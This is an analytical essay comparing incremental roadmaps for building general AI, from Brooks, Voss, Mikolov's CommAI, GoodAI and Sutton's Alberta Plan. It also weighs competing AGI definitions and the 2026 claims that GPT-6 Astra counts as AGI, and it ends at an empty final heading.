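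Another reason, given in Rodney Brooks's 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*, is that builders can test a small but complete system as a whole. His group gave its robots one layer of control that avoided obstacles, then a second that made them wander, then a third that made them head for distant places. The group got each layer working in a real building before adding the next. If separate teams build vision and planning, each team has to guess what the other will supply, and they discover wrong guesses only when they connect the parts.

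A designer can also keep the range of tasks wide and raise their difficulty. Voss planned to begin with roughly the abilities of an animal because he thought that human thinking needs only modest structural improvements on those abilities. He cited as evidence the small genetic differences between people and higher animals and the short time that evolution took to produce them. His first tests were three jobs in simulated worlds: watching the screens and alarm panels of a building, naming a hundred objects on request, and finding rewards in a maze full of moving things. He admitted that other programs had done all of these many times, but he thought it was new for one system to do them without task-specific programming.

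This fits well with Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' idea that generality and capability need separate measures. The genetic evidence is weaker, because a few changes to a genome can have large effects that may be very hard for an engineer to reproduce.

The remaining argument is that natural intelligence developed from simple to complex. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested programming a machine with the mind of a child and then educating it. He estimated that about 60 people would need 50 years to program an adult mind by hand, and he wanted a quicker way. Mikolov and colleagues mistake this for his estimate for the child machine, which makes their plan look more different from his than it is. Turing hoped that a child's brain contained so little mechanism that programming something like it would be easy. He had taught a few things to a child machine of his own, but he thought his teaching method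 was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Brooks made the same argument from evolution. Single-celled life is about 3.5 billion years old and writing only about 5,000, so he inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can move about and survive. The dates are poor evidence for this, because evolution works by trial and error and was not directed at language. Evolution has also already shaped a child's brain, so a child is not a very simple starting point. Mikolov and colleagues acknowledge that their machine, which starts out blank, would have to acquire what evolution provides as well as what a child learns.

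### A school in a world of text

The roadmap of Mikolov and colleagues has three characters. The Learner is the machine, the Teacher sets tasks and gives rewards, and the Environment is a flat world of cells with walls, water and a few objects such as apples. The developers script the Teacher and the Environment in advance, and everything happens in text. The education runs roughly as follows:

1. The Learner repeats single characters, then words, and gets a reward for doing so correctly.
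2. It issues commands to the Environment and gets a reward only if they have the intended effect. Ordering a move into a wall earns nothing.
3. It learns categories. If the Teacher tells it to turn, it has to find out that turning left and turning right both count.
4. It breaks larger orders into steps. Finding an apple, for instance, means moving and looking until an apple appears.
5. It learns to ask the Teacher for directions when this is faster than a random search.
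6. It learns to read ordinary text, so that it can use the internet and work with people.

As the tasks get harder, rewards become rarer. A Learner should keep its old methods as it learns new ones. For example, a Learner that needs to pick something up may at first try the name of every object it knows. It later learns to look first, but it should still be able to try the names when it is too dark to see.

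The first version has no camera, no body and almost no initial knowledge. Mikolov and colleagues left these things out because they thought the more basic problem was that the methods of 2015 could not store skills in a long-term memory and combine them. A text world exposes this problem with little effort, because the developers know that every task has a solution and don't have to process video to check whether the Learner has solved it.

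One objection to starting in a small simulated world is that researchers had already tried it. In 1971, Terry Winograd described a program that could discuss and move simulated toy blocks, but researchers gave up this line of work when such programs could not cope with larger worlds. Mikolov and colleagues reply that people had written the knowledge in those programs by hand, so a larger world always required them to write more. Their Learner would acquire its own knowledge, and people would need to script only its school. This is a good reply if the Learner does learn to learn, but the script also determines what it can practise. Mikolov and colleagues concede that a simulation may lead researchers to overrate some arbitrary problem, and that it may be important to introduce the real world relatively soon.

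*CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017) turned the proposal into a free test environment. Its simplest tasks, CommAI-mini, leave out even the apples. The machine reads a rule about strings of letters and has to say whether a given string obeys it, or write one that does. If the rule is "AB", ABAB passes. If it is "HL and RM and BT", the string has to use all three letter pairs and nothing else. Harder rules forbid a pair. Everything, including the instructions and corrections, arrives one bit at a time, so the machine has to discover letters and words before it can understand the question.

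A machine that combines its skills should learn to write such strings much faster if it has already learned to recognise them, and the tasks can test this. Baroni and colleagues conjectured that the methods of 2017 could not solve the tasks without an astronomical number of examples.

Nobody has yet trained a machine on the whole curriculum. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, called the roadmap the only proposed description of the full training of a human-level system, but they noted that it contains no concrete proposals for the hardest parts, including long-term memory. A 2026 language model should handle the rules of CommAI-mini easily in ordinary text. That would not refute the conjecture, because the model would already have learned letters, words and English from vast numbers of examples.

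### GoodAI's five stages

The company GoodAI planned a similar school, with pictures and simplified physics as well as language. Rosa and Feyereisl (2016), in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, divide the work into five stages, numbered from 0:

- At stage 0 there is no code.
- At stage 1 the system has learned nothing, but its programmers have given it a few very general abilities, such as reusing one skill to acquire another.
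- At stage 2 a teacher trains it in simple general skills and a simple language. It mostly imitates and explores little, because exploration is inefficient for a system that can do almost nothing.
- At stage 3 it understands instructions and criticism in language, so it seldom needs a built-in reward signal, and it starts to explore for itself.
- At stage 4 it reaches human level.

They compare this to a child who has to get to the airport. A newborn will never find the way by trying things at random, but a child who has learned to walk and open doors might. The parents could teach both skills without knowing that the child would one day have to get there. For the same reason, stage 2 leaves out specific facts such as the capital of the Czech Republic.

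Rosa and Feyereisl also define progress unusually strictly. They consider chess an open problem until a system learns it by building on simpler skills, no matter how well other programs already play. This standard excludes Deep Blue, but it also makes outside help hard to use, because a researcher who wanted to solve one of GoodAI's open problems might first need a copy of GoodAI's current system.

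They list several other weaknesses. Designing lessons and supervising the system might take more human work than is feasible. A system may also get stuck with what it learned first, like a child who always walks and so never discovers that flying would be quicker. Nothing guarantees that it will keep behaving sensibly once the teacher stops giving rewards.

GoodAI opened a contest for gradual learning in 2017, and the first round used the CommAI software. ToyArchitecture, a design by Vítků and colleagues that uses many small local models, followed in 2019. In 2024 the company released Charlie Mnemonic, an assistant that adds long-term memory to a large language model. The company was still pursuing learning that accumulates, but it now took the general skills from a language model instead of teaching them from stage 1.

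### Milestones without a route

In 2009 a workshop at the University of Tennessee tried to agree on a single roadmap, and Adams and colleagues published the result in 2012. They put milestones on a chart with two axes, one for a child's individual mental development and one for its involvement with other people and their culture. Gruetzemacher and Paradice count seven:

| Milestone | What the system has to do |
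|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many games, including ones its makers have never seen, from picture, sound and score |
| Preschool | Play, build and talk with a teacher, as a robot or in a virtual world |
| Reading | Work through the school reading curriculum and pass the children's tests |
| Stories and scenes | Retell a story as a film sequence, or describe a film in words |
| School | Learn from the textbook in a real high-school class, as a figure on a screen |
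| Coffee | Enter an unfamiliar house, find what it needs and make coffee |
| Employment | Learn the jobs that people do for pay |

The milestones have no fixed order. Projects based on logic usually begin with language and reasoning, while others begin with perception and movement, so any official order would have favoured one group. Leaving the order open avoided taking sides, but it also meant giving up the argument that later abilities depend on earlier ones.

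Early systems may also leave out low-level abilities. In the school milestone, the system doesn't have to see or hear. Equipment converts what happens in the classroom into symbols, and where the equipment isn't good enough, hidden staff do the conversion without the pupils' knowledge. This lets researchers study learning from a textbook without waiting for good speech recognition. The risk is that the staff also do some of the system's thinking, for example by deciding which of thirty voices to report.

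Adams and colleagues repeat a warning from Laird and Wray that an architecture that meets some of the requirements for AGI may be impossible to extend to the rest. They also note that a team could pass a long list of tests with a "big switch statement", a program that recognises each test and starts a specialised program for it. Their rough measure of partial progress, which covers 14 areas of competence such as memory, planning and social interaction, does not rule this out. By this measure, a system that does well in 25% of the areas, across several milestones, is interesting. At 50% its makers can claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they are almost there.

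The fixed expert could cover 13 of the 14 areas, or 93%, and miss only learning. Adams and colleagues answer that many of the areas require learning and generalisation, so even the switch would be choosing among programs that can learn a great deal. In that case, the tasks matter much more than the percentage, and the value of the measure depends on how well they are written.

The workshop did not produce the roadmap it sought. Gruetzemacher and Paradice report that the 13 experts tended to favour routes that suited their own research. The disappointed organisers concluded that AGI is like a mountain with many paths, and that it is hard to tell which is easiest. By 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought that progress in video games had called 43.75% of the chart into question, and that language models had arguably raised the total to more than half. They warned against taking these numbers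 as realistic measures of progress. The percentages are shares of the chart, so they depend on how large a milestone such as the coffee test is drawn, not on how hard it is.

The video-game milestone was also further off in 2019 than their figure implies. It requires success at unfamiliar games, but the famous game-playing systems of the 2010s trained separately on each game, for far longer than a person would need. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come much closer to the milestone, although the games in that benchmark are simple.

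### Voss's detour

Voss has pursued a staged plan for more than 20 years. He writes in *The Secret is Out* that his prototype produced several impressive demonstrations around 2019. The company then turned to call-centre software. To make the system reliable quickly, it added many hand-written rules for language, logic and business, knowingly entering what Voss calls the "Narrow AI Trap". The commercial version has earned more than $100 million.

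In late 2024 the team resumed work on AGI. It removed the hand-written rules, restored vision and other senses, and began teaching the system as one would a child from the age of three. About half of the 12 employees design lessons and tests. Voss reports that the system has reached roughly the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old, and that the team is trying to bring it to the level of a five-year-old. He gives no test scores, so his claim is hard to assess.

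The detour shows a practical danger of limited versions. Customers pay for performance at a particular job, and the quickest way to improve that performance is usually to add knowledge about the job, which makes the system less general. The restart also departs from the original order, because its new course of lessons teaches language almost from the beginning. In 2002 Voss called language a costly sideshow at such an early stage.

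### The Alberta Plan

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew up the Alberta Plan in 2022 with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. The plan has twelve steps. In the first, a system learns from one observation at a time to make predictions in a changing world, using features its designers supply. In the second, it finds its own features. It then learns to predict and control a stream of experience, and later to plan with a model it has learned. The last steps combine these parts into prototypes.

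Under the Alberta Plan, researchers take one difficulty at a time and try to solve it fully in the simplest setting where it arises. The first step therefore leaves out actions, rewards and language, but it includes continual learning, which most other first versions of AI systems leave out. Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* lists the plan's two main emphases as continual learning and meta-learning, which means getting better at learning itself.

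Sutton's later work focuses on one of the prototypes, called Oak. The blogger galtay, in notes on one of Sutton's talks, explains that the name is short for "Options and Knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, and the knowledge is what the agent learns by following its options to the end. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of another talk, adds that every part of the agent learns continually and that each weight has its own learning rate, which the agent adjusts as it learns.

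MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that hosted a version of the talk, lists five steps by which the agent builds up its abilities. A household robot might go through them like this:

1. It creates a new feature, such as "the drawer is open".
2. It sets itself the problem of bringing that about.
3. It learns to open the drawer.
4. It learns what the world is like afterwards.
5. It plans with "open the drawer" as a single action.

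The agent can then start again with a feature that depends on open drawers, such as "the spoons are on the table". This is a concrete way that later abilities can grow out of earlier ones, and it doesn't need a teacher to divide the task. But the agent needs a good way to choose among features, because a kitchen has an enormous number of them and hardly any are worth planning for.

So far the plan has produced methods for some of its steps but no complete Oak agent. In 2026 Sutton founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab as in its earliest stages, with the distant goal of a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts, about what a few light bulbs use.

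In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says neural networks' tendency to forget old tasks is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a method that keeps resetting a few little-used units in a network while it learns. His group showed in 2024 that the method preserves a network's ability to learn new things. Those experiments don't establish that it also prevents forgetting, which is a different problem.

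### Steps that may lead nowhere

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that researchers had been making the same mistake since the 1950s. They got a simple version to work and assumed that the same approach would eventually succeed in full, though the early success gave them no reason to expect that. He called this the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

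In AI, the blocks world and early work on chess did not lead as far as people hoped. Other first steps have led to major advances. The Wright brothers' first flight covered 37 metres in 1903, and 16 years later an aircraft crossed the Atlantic nonstop. The later aircraft was bigger and stronger but stayed up for the same reason, whereas a monkey cannot leave the planet by getting better at climbing trees. Dreyfus is therefore right that a working first version proves little on its own. A designer has to explain why the same principle should carry the system further, and ideally which obstacle would stop it.

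Goertzel, by contrast, worries that critics will reject a good first version because it achieves too little. His 2014 overview suggests that general intelligence may depend on "cognitive synergy", in which memory, learning, reasoning and other processes help one another overcome difficulties. A system that lacks one of them may then perform little better than a much simpler narrow program. As a crude illustration, if five parts each work at some fraction of their full quality and the results multiply, the system achieves 3% of its potential with every part at 50%, 33% at 80%, and 77% at 95%, so most of the visible progress comes at the end.

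This may well be true of some designs, but it could excuse any failure, because a project that shows nothing for ten years looks the same whether its parts are about to work together or never will. Goertzel's supporters can do better by predicting how pairs of parts will perform. If a planner alone solves 10% of a set of problems, a memory alone solves another 10%, and the two together solve 50%, that is evidence of synergy long before the whole system is impressive.

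In *Holistic Intelligence* (2009), the Icelandic AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson and his co-author Nivel objected to the usual way of extending AI systems, which is to join hand-made modules like Lego bricks. They argued that engineers who work this way will manage only slightly more complex systems before integration becomes too much work. The number of possible connections between pairs of modules alone grows quickly, from 45 with 10 modules to 780 with 40.

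Thórisson and Nivel's main argument concerns functions that affect every part of a system. They name attention, learning and a sense of time. A household robot may have good separate modules for laundry, dishes and playing with the cat. If the cat jumps into the washing machine while the robot is doing another job, the robot has to notice, understand what this means and switch tasks in time, but no module is responsible for doing so. A sense of time also affects the whole system, since a robot that has to reach the bank before it closes must allow for the deadline in its walking, planning and even thinking. They conclude that designers must build such functions in from the outset.

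Their objection applies to first versions that leave out the wrong things, not to all small first versions. A robot with a poor camera can get a better one later, but a robot whose modules can't learn may need a complete redesign. AERA, the architecture that Nivel and Thórisson later built with colleagues, started from a small seed that already had learning and attention.

Current AI agents are a partial counterexample. Their builders connect a language model to search engines, code interpreters and files, and the combination works much better than Thórisson and Nivel would have predicted. Text helps because every tool can return its output as text, and the model can often interpret unfamiliar output on its own. Builders have found learning during use the hardest function to add this way, as Thórisson and Nivel would have expected.

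### Language models got their breadth first

The most general systems of 2026 are language models, which came from none of these plans and developed in a different order. Their makers trained them to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. By 2019, as Gruetzemacher and Paradice noted, such models could write impressively about common topics and answer elementary questions about a passage, without any adjustment for the task. They were unreliable at almost everything, but they could attempt a very wide range of tasks.

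Later versions mainly improved across that range. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on most of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, but not on long-term memory storage. Lasting learning is still the clearest gap in Astra.

This history fits poorly with the argument from evolution and childhood. Language models wrote essays without first learning to move, and they solved research problems in mathematics before robots could work reliably in an ordinary kitchen. Mikolov and colleagues put reading ordinary text near the end of their course, after a long series of simple lessons about objects such as apples, whereas language models began with it. Their example of a finished assistant finds a 15-minute exercise video for an elderly woman and then suggests that she walk to the shops. Language-model agents can do this today without having been trained on that course.

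Language models could skip the early stages of human development because they learned from human writing, which records much of what people learn by growing up with bodies in a physical world. This shortcut works worst for physical skills, which people seldom write down. Child development may therefore still be a useful guide to building a household robot, though a poor one for building a system that does mathematics.

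The history of language models supports the other arguments better. Every version was a complete system that people could test on anything they liked, as Brooks recommended, although he wanted the tests done in the physical world. Each version kept the range of the last and handled harder problems, which is what Voss hoped for from his animal. Mikolov and colleagues were right that one language interface could work for almost any task.

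Sutton thinks that language models will not lead much further. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that he calls them a "dead end" for superintelligence. In the interview with Sequoia Capital he is more careful and treats them as both a good and a bad example of his "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use more computing power eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge. Language models use enormous computing power, but they depend on what people have written, and the world contains far more than that. He expects this dependence to hold them back.

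Developers now also train models on data that other models produce. Javed objects that people still have to decide which of these data are good. That isn't always true, because a program can check a mathematical proof or the solution to a puzzle, and a model can learn from the ones that pass. His objection is stronger for his own example, a drone that has to find its way by echoes like a bat. Someone would have to build a good simulator first, whereas an agent that learned from experience could correct its own simulator.

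The history also wasn't a fair contest between language models and the staged plans. Language models had huge budgets, while Voss has 12 employees and the Tennessee workshop had 13 participants. The history shows that a system can gain broad abilities without following the stages of childhood, but not that the staged plans would have failed with the same resources, or that language models can have continual learning added later.

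### When a limited version is evidence of progress

An increment is evidence of progress towards generality if the new version can do or learn things its builders did not prepare it for. If the hundredth task takes the programmers as long as the first, they are adding cases to a big switch statement, no matter how many tasks the system can do. Voss's call-centre rules fail this test, even though they improved the product.

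What the system learned earlier should also help it later. Evaluators can check this by giving the same new task to an experienced system and to a fresh copy:

saving = 1 − (experience the experienced system needs / experience the fresh copy needs)

If the fresh copy needs 1,000 examples and the experienced system needs 200, the saving is 80%. If both need 1,000, the earlier stages contributed nothing to this task. A negative saving means the earlier stages made the task harder to learn. The comparison is fair only if the new task is related to the old ones but does not duplicate them.

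*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) made this kind of comparison with five leading AI agents on nine families of related research tasks. On average, agents that kept their earlier code, hypotheses and procedures found stronger solutions sooner. But only one of the five, Sonnet 4.6, still had a substantial advantage under stricter comparisons, including one that matched the number of candidate solutions. Some agents began well but lost the benefit because they stuck to old ideas, searched poorly afterwards or chose the wrong final solution. Keeping experience and using it well are separate abilities, so adding a memory to a system counts as progress towards continual learning only if it reduces the work needed on later tasks.

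The builders should also be able to extend the system without replacing its core or losing its existing abilities. If every new stage needs a new architecture, the earlier systems were not early versions of the later one, though their builders may have learned a lot from them.

A first version can fairly safely have poor eyesight, a small vocabulary and slow responses if its builders can show that better parts will fit. Leaving out attention and learning during use is risky, for the reasons that Thórisson and Nivel give. A designer who does so should explain how to add them later and test this early on a small scale, when a failure would ruin only a prototype and not, as it could ten years later, the whole project.

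## How the designers' target compares with other definitions

Voss, Mikolov and Sutton plan very different systems, but they have much the same first target, a system with finite resources that can learn a wide range of things, even if its first skills are modest. Most other people who use the term AGI, including the laboratories that now say it has arrived, mean a finished system and compare its results with what people can do.

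### Learning or doing, and over what range

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do. The table classifies some definitions this way, based on their wording.

| Range of tasks | Must be able to learn them | Must be able to do them |
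|---|---|---|
| Anything | Wang's adaptive system | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence |
| Anything important | Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | – |
| Anything people can do | ARC Prize's definition | Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities |
| Important things people can do | – | OpenAI's charter |

The designers' target belongs in the learning column, but none of the four rows fits it. Every row sets a range that a system must cover completely, whereas the designers' first version needs to cover only a wide variety of easy things. The map does not show how hard the tasks are. Musser treats level of ability as separate from generality, and notes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general.

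Goldfeder and colleagues also consider an axis for whether a system has subjective experience. They omit it because nobody can test for it, and the omission makes no difference to a designer.

### Three tests of a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a definition of the field's goal should pass three tests. It should be feasible, meaning that somebody could in principle build a system that meets it. It should be consistent, so a definition that claims generality has to be truly general. It should be assessable, with a clear measure of progress. They list seven definitions and say that each fails at least one test. Only six are distinct, because the sentence from OpenAI's charter appears twice. They credit it once to Morris and colleagues and call it inconsistent, and once to OpenAI and call it impossible to assess.

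Several of the criticisms depend on the word "general". If Hendrycks and colleagues had called their target "educated-adult AI" and kept the same ten abilities and tests, the charge of inconsistency would not apply, because it rests on the claim that people are not general. Only the milder complaint that the target is unnecessarily narrow would remain. The verdicts on Chollet, Demis Hassabis and the first appearance of the charter depend on the word in the same way. Chollet had written that human cognition is general only "in a limited sense", which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms, but it is one only if "general" has to mean "universal".

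They expect this reply, and answer that wording matters a great deal when a whole field is choosing its goal, because researchers who believe that people are general may aim only to copy people. That could happen, but the solution is to add useful tasks that people can't do, and a definition can include those under any name.

The two verdicts of "not feasible" don't depend on the word, but they are weak for other reasons. No finite system can do well in every computable environment, so a designer who promised an investor universal intelligence couldn't deliver it. But Legg and Hutter proposed it as a scale, which can rank systems even if none can reach the top. Morris and colleagues ask only for human-level performance across a wide range of tasks. Humanity as a whole already does all those tasks with finite brains, so finite resources don't make this infeasible. The verdict also includes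 the criticism that they prefer performance to adaptation, but they require a general system to be able to learn new skills.

The charter's second failure is the fairest of the verdicts, because nobody has a complete list of economically valuable work and the list keeps growing. Goldfeder and colleagues think definitions based on learning avoid this problem because they have an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. But speed depends on which resource is measured. One system might learn a card game from 10 hands and an hour of computing, and another from 1,000 hands and a minute of computing. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people, but at many times the cost. An evaluator has to say which resource counts before calling one learner faster than another.

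### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't use the word "general". Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI, is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills.

SAI has some trouble passing its own tests. Read literally, it isn't feasible, because nobody can exceed a careful human player at noughts and crosses, where perfect play always leads to a draw. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" would fix that. The word "useful" is harder to fix. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards of usefulness but leave the choice open, so somebody still has to decide which tasks matter, as with the charter. An evaluator also can't time a system on every possible task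 and would have to use a sample. But sampling works equally well for definitions based on doing, which removes much of the advantage that Goldfeder and colleagues claim for SAI. They also object to measuring progress against people, yet their definition uses human performance as its pass mark.

Their slogan is that folding proteins and folding laundry are jobs for two different AIs. They argue that DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted protein structures so well because its builders designed it for that one task. Training a single network on tasks that compete for its capacity can make it worse at each, which researchers call negative transfer. Some large models already limit this by sending different inputs to different specialised parts.

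This seems to conflict with a definition under which one system can adapt to any human task. The two are compatible if the system that adapts is a learner, and one copy of it specialises in proteins while another specialises in laundry. But then the learner has the breadth that AGI researchers call general, and the remaining disagreement is about whether to keep the skills in one system. A household robot should keep them together because it may have to notice a smoking pan while it folds the laundry.

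SAI is close to the designers' target in making learning central, but it describes an end goal that no basic model could meet, since none will exceed people at everything. Its measure, learning speed, is more useful to a designer than its threshold, because it can show progress in a system that is still bad at nearly everything. Neither the measure nor the threshold accounts for whether the system keeps what it learned, so a system that mastered each task faster than anyone and forgot it the same day would get a perfect score.

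### The four test cases under each definition

| Definition | Chess program | Fixed expert | Simple learner | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' target | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voss and Wang | No | No | Yes, modestly | Yes |
| Universal intelligence (a score) | Very low | Low | Higher | Uncertain |
| ARC Prize | No | No | No | Yes |
| Legg's minimal AGI | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ten abilities | No | No, but up to 90% | No | Rarely |
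| Competent AGI on the grid | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's charter | No | Probably | No | No |
| SAI | No | No | No | No |

The simple learner meets the designers' target because it can add skills, even though it has hardly any. The fixed expert fails because it cannot add to its huge stock of skills. The results are reversed under the charter, provided that the ten thousand tasks cover most paid work.

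Both verdicts are reasonable, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. If the simple learner starts with 50 skills and learns one more every day, it will take about 27 years to reach ten thousand, and all of them will be easy. An employer who needs work done this year should choose the fixed expert. But if 5% of the fixed expert's tasks go out of use each year, fewer than half will be left after 14 years, and the expert can't learn new ones. Someone who wants a system to build on should choose the simple learner, as long as there is some reason to think its way of learning will work on harder tasks.

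The distinction between learning and doing explains only part of the table. ARC Prize's definition emphasizes learning, but the simple learner still doesn't meet it because most human skills are beyond that system. The definitions in the middle of the table require both the ability to learn and a human level of skill, and neither imaginary system has both.

An ordinary adult would not meet the last three definitions either. Each requires one system to have something closer to the abilities of a whole workforce, or more. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call artificial superintelligence.

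### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to Astra.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further on 6 September and wrote that "AGI has arrived". He mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). He also promised 400,000 more. OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In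 the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026).

Neither man said what he meant by AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman agreed with the interviewer that the meaning was still unsettled. He also recalled how much Turing's idea of a child machine had inspired him when he was learning to program. That idea is very close to the designers' target. Astra meets only part of it, because it learns quickly within a task but keeps nothing for the next one unless somebody saves its notes.

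AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) gives the fullest check of the two claims, comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. It mainly finds that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. Many of the proposed tests also have no direct result for Astra. The entries for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which asks whether a machine can create something that its designers can't explain, cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The comparison also includes ten tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, on which eight successes would count as strong evidence of generality.

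The available results range from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, to 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These gaps are hard to interpret because 41% on a very hard test may be better than most people could do.

AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it isn't evidence that Astra could have found the proof itself.

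Another weakness is reliability. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 can complete tasks of about 12 hours on its own if a 50% success rate is enough, but only tasks of 70 minutes if the required rate is 80%. The range of jobs it can do therefore depends heavily on how often the user can accept failure.

### Who said no, and why

ARC Prize had the best reason to call Astra AGI, since the model had just scored 99.9% on the foundation's hardest test. It called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. OpenAI's launch page quotes only praise from the foundation's Greg Kamradt, who called Astra the best model it had ever tested. The praise is compatible with the refusal to call Astra AGI, because a model can make progress towards generalization without reaching the threshold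 for AGI.

The refusal raises the question of what would change the foundation's mind. The foundation says its tests measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and it defines AGI by the skills a human can acquire. On that definition, the gap closes when nobody can find a skill that people learn more efficiently than AI does. But the foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own design. Few people would do well on a demanding test of either. If the next ARC test measures them, failing it will be weak evidence that a system can't learn what people can.

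Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such examples would count heavily against a claim to minimal AGI, and Legg's months of open testing are meant to find them. They would matter less for the designers' target, since the simple learner can't do most of what an eight-year-old can.

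Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unsupported, but not to think it false, because without a stable definition nobody can show that Astra falls short either. Huxiu makes a similar mistake in treating the disagreement itself as proof that AGI hasn't arrived, since a disagreement about whether 1.85 metres counts as tall is no evidence of anyone's height.

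Two veterans of AGI research gave Musser more specific objections. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would learn far better than today's models from far less reading, which is essentially Chollet's view. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is an odd one to make about a candidate for human-level AI, because a system that could do everything Goertzel can would meet nearly every definition in the table.

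### The case that AGI is already here

The best opposing argument is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* seven months before Astra. In it, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) concluded that the language models of the time were already AGI by reasonable standards. All four work in philosophy, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego, and Erika Johnson of that university has summarised their reasoning.

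For the designers, general intelligence means broad ability across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. It doesn't have to be perfect, because experts make mistakes and have false memories, or cover every subject, since nobody does. It also doesn't have to work like a human brain or exceed human ability.

For evidence they use three tiers of increasing difficulty, on the grounds that we judge people in the same way, without one decisive test:

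- The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people.
- The expert tier covers gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which hardly any person achieves.

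Chen and colleagues thought leading models had reached the first two tiers. The Navier–Stokes proof suggests that at least one unreleased model has since begun to reach the third.

Their argument works well against anyone who demands that an AI never make things up or that it master every field. It is less convincing about learning. All three tiers test what a system can do, so the fixed expert could reach the second tier if its ten thousand tasks included conversation, olympiad problems and the rest. According to Erika Johnson's summary, they complain that industry leaders expect "instant learning", which is more than we ask of people. But we do expect people to remember next week what they learned today, and nearly every adult can do so.

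They could reply that a person with severe amnesia can't do it either, and still talks and reasons intelligently. This is a good reply if the question is whether a system is intelligent during a conversation, but a designer needs to know how much help the system would need. Someone who can't form new memories needs a great deal of help to live in an unfamiliar house, and a household robot with the same limitation would too.

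Agüera y Arcas dates AGI even earlier. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already general because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He suggests to Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that it opens up all other tasks to a system that masters it. Some people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but he sees no such clean separation in language models. He is right that one can ask a model to do an open-ended set of things, and this was a large change from earlier AI. But generality depends on the range of tasks a system succeeds at, and a system can accept any request and still fail at most of them.

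Newer models have narrowed the difference between the two. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania researcher who studies the use of AI, asked whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached AGI. He took AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, which leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people and most jobs as a whole. His answer was "almost". Fable still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though the gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts and have become harder to describe.

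Mollick's definition sets a high standard for what a system can do. The adult would fail to meet it, but the fixed expert could meet it without ever learning anything. A model can therefore come very close to AGI in his sense without our knowing whether it builds on what it learned last month, which is the designers' question.

### A procedure for judging definitions

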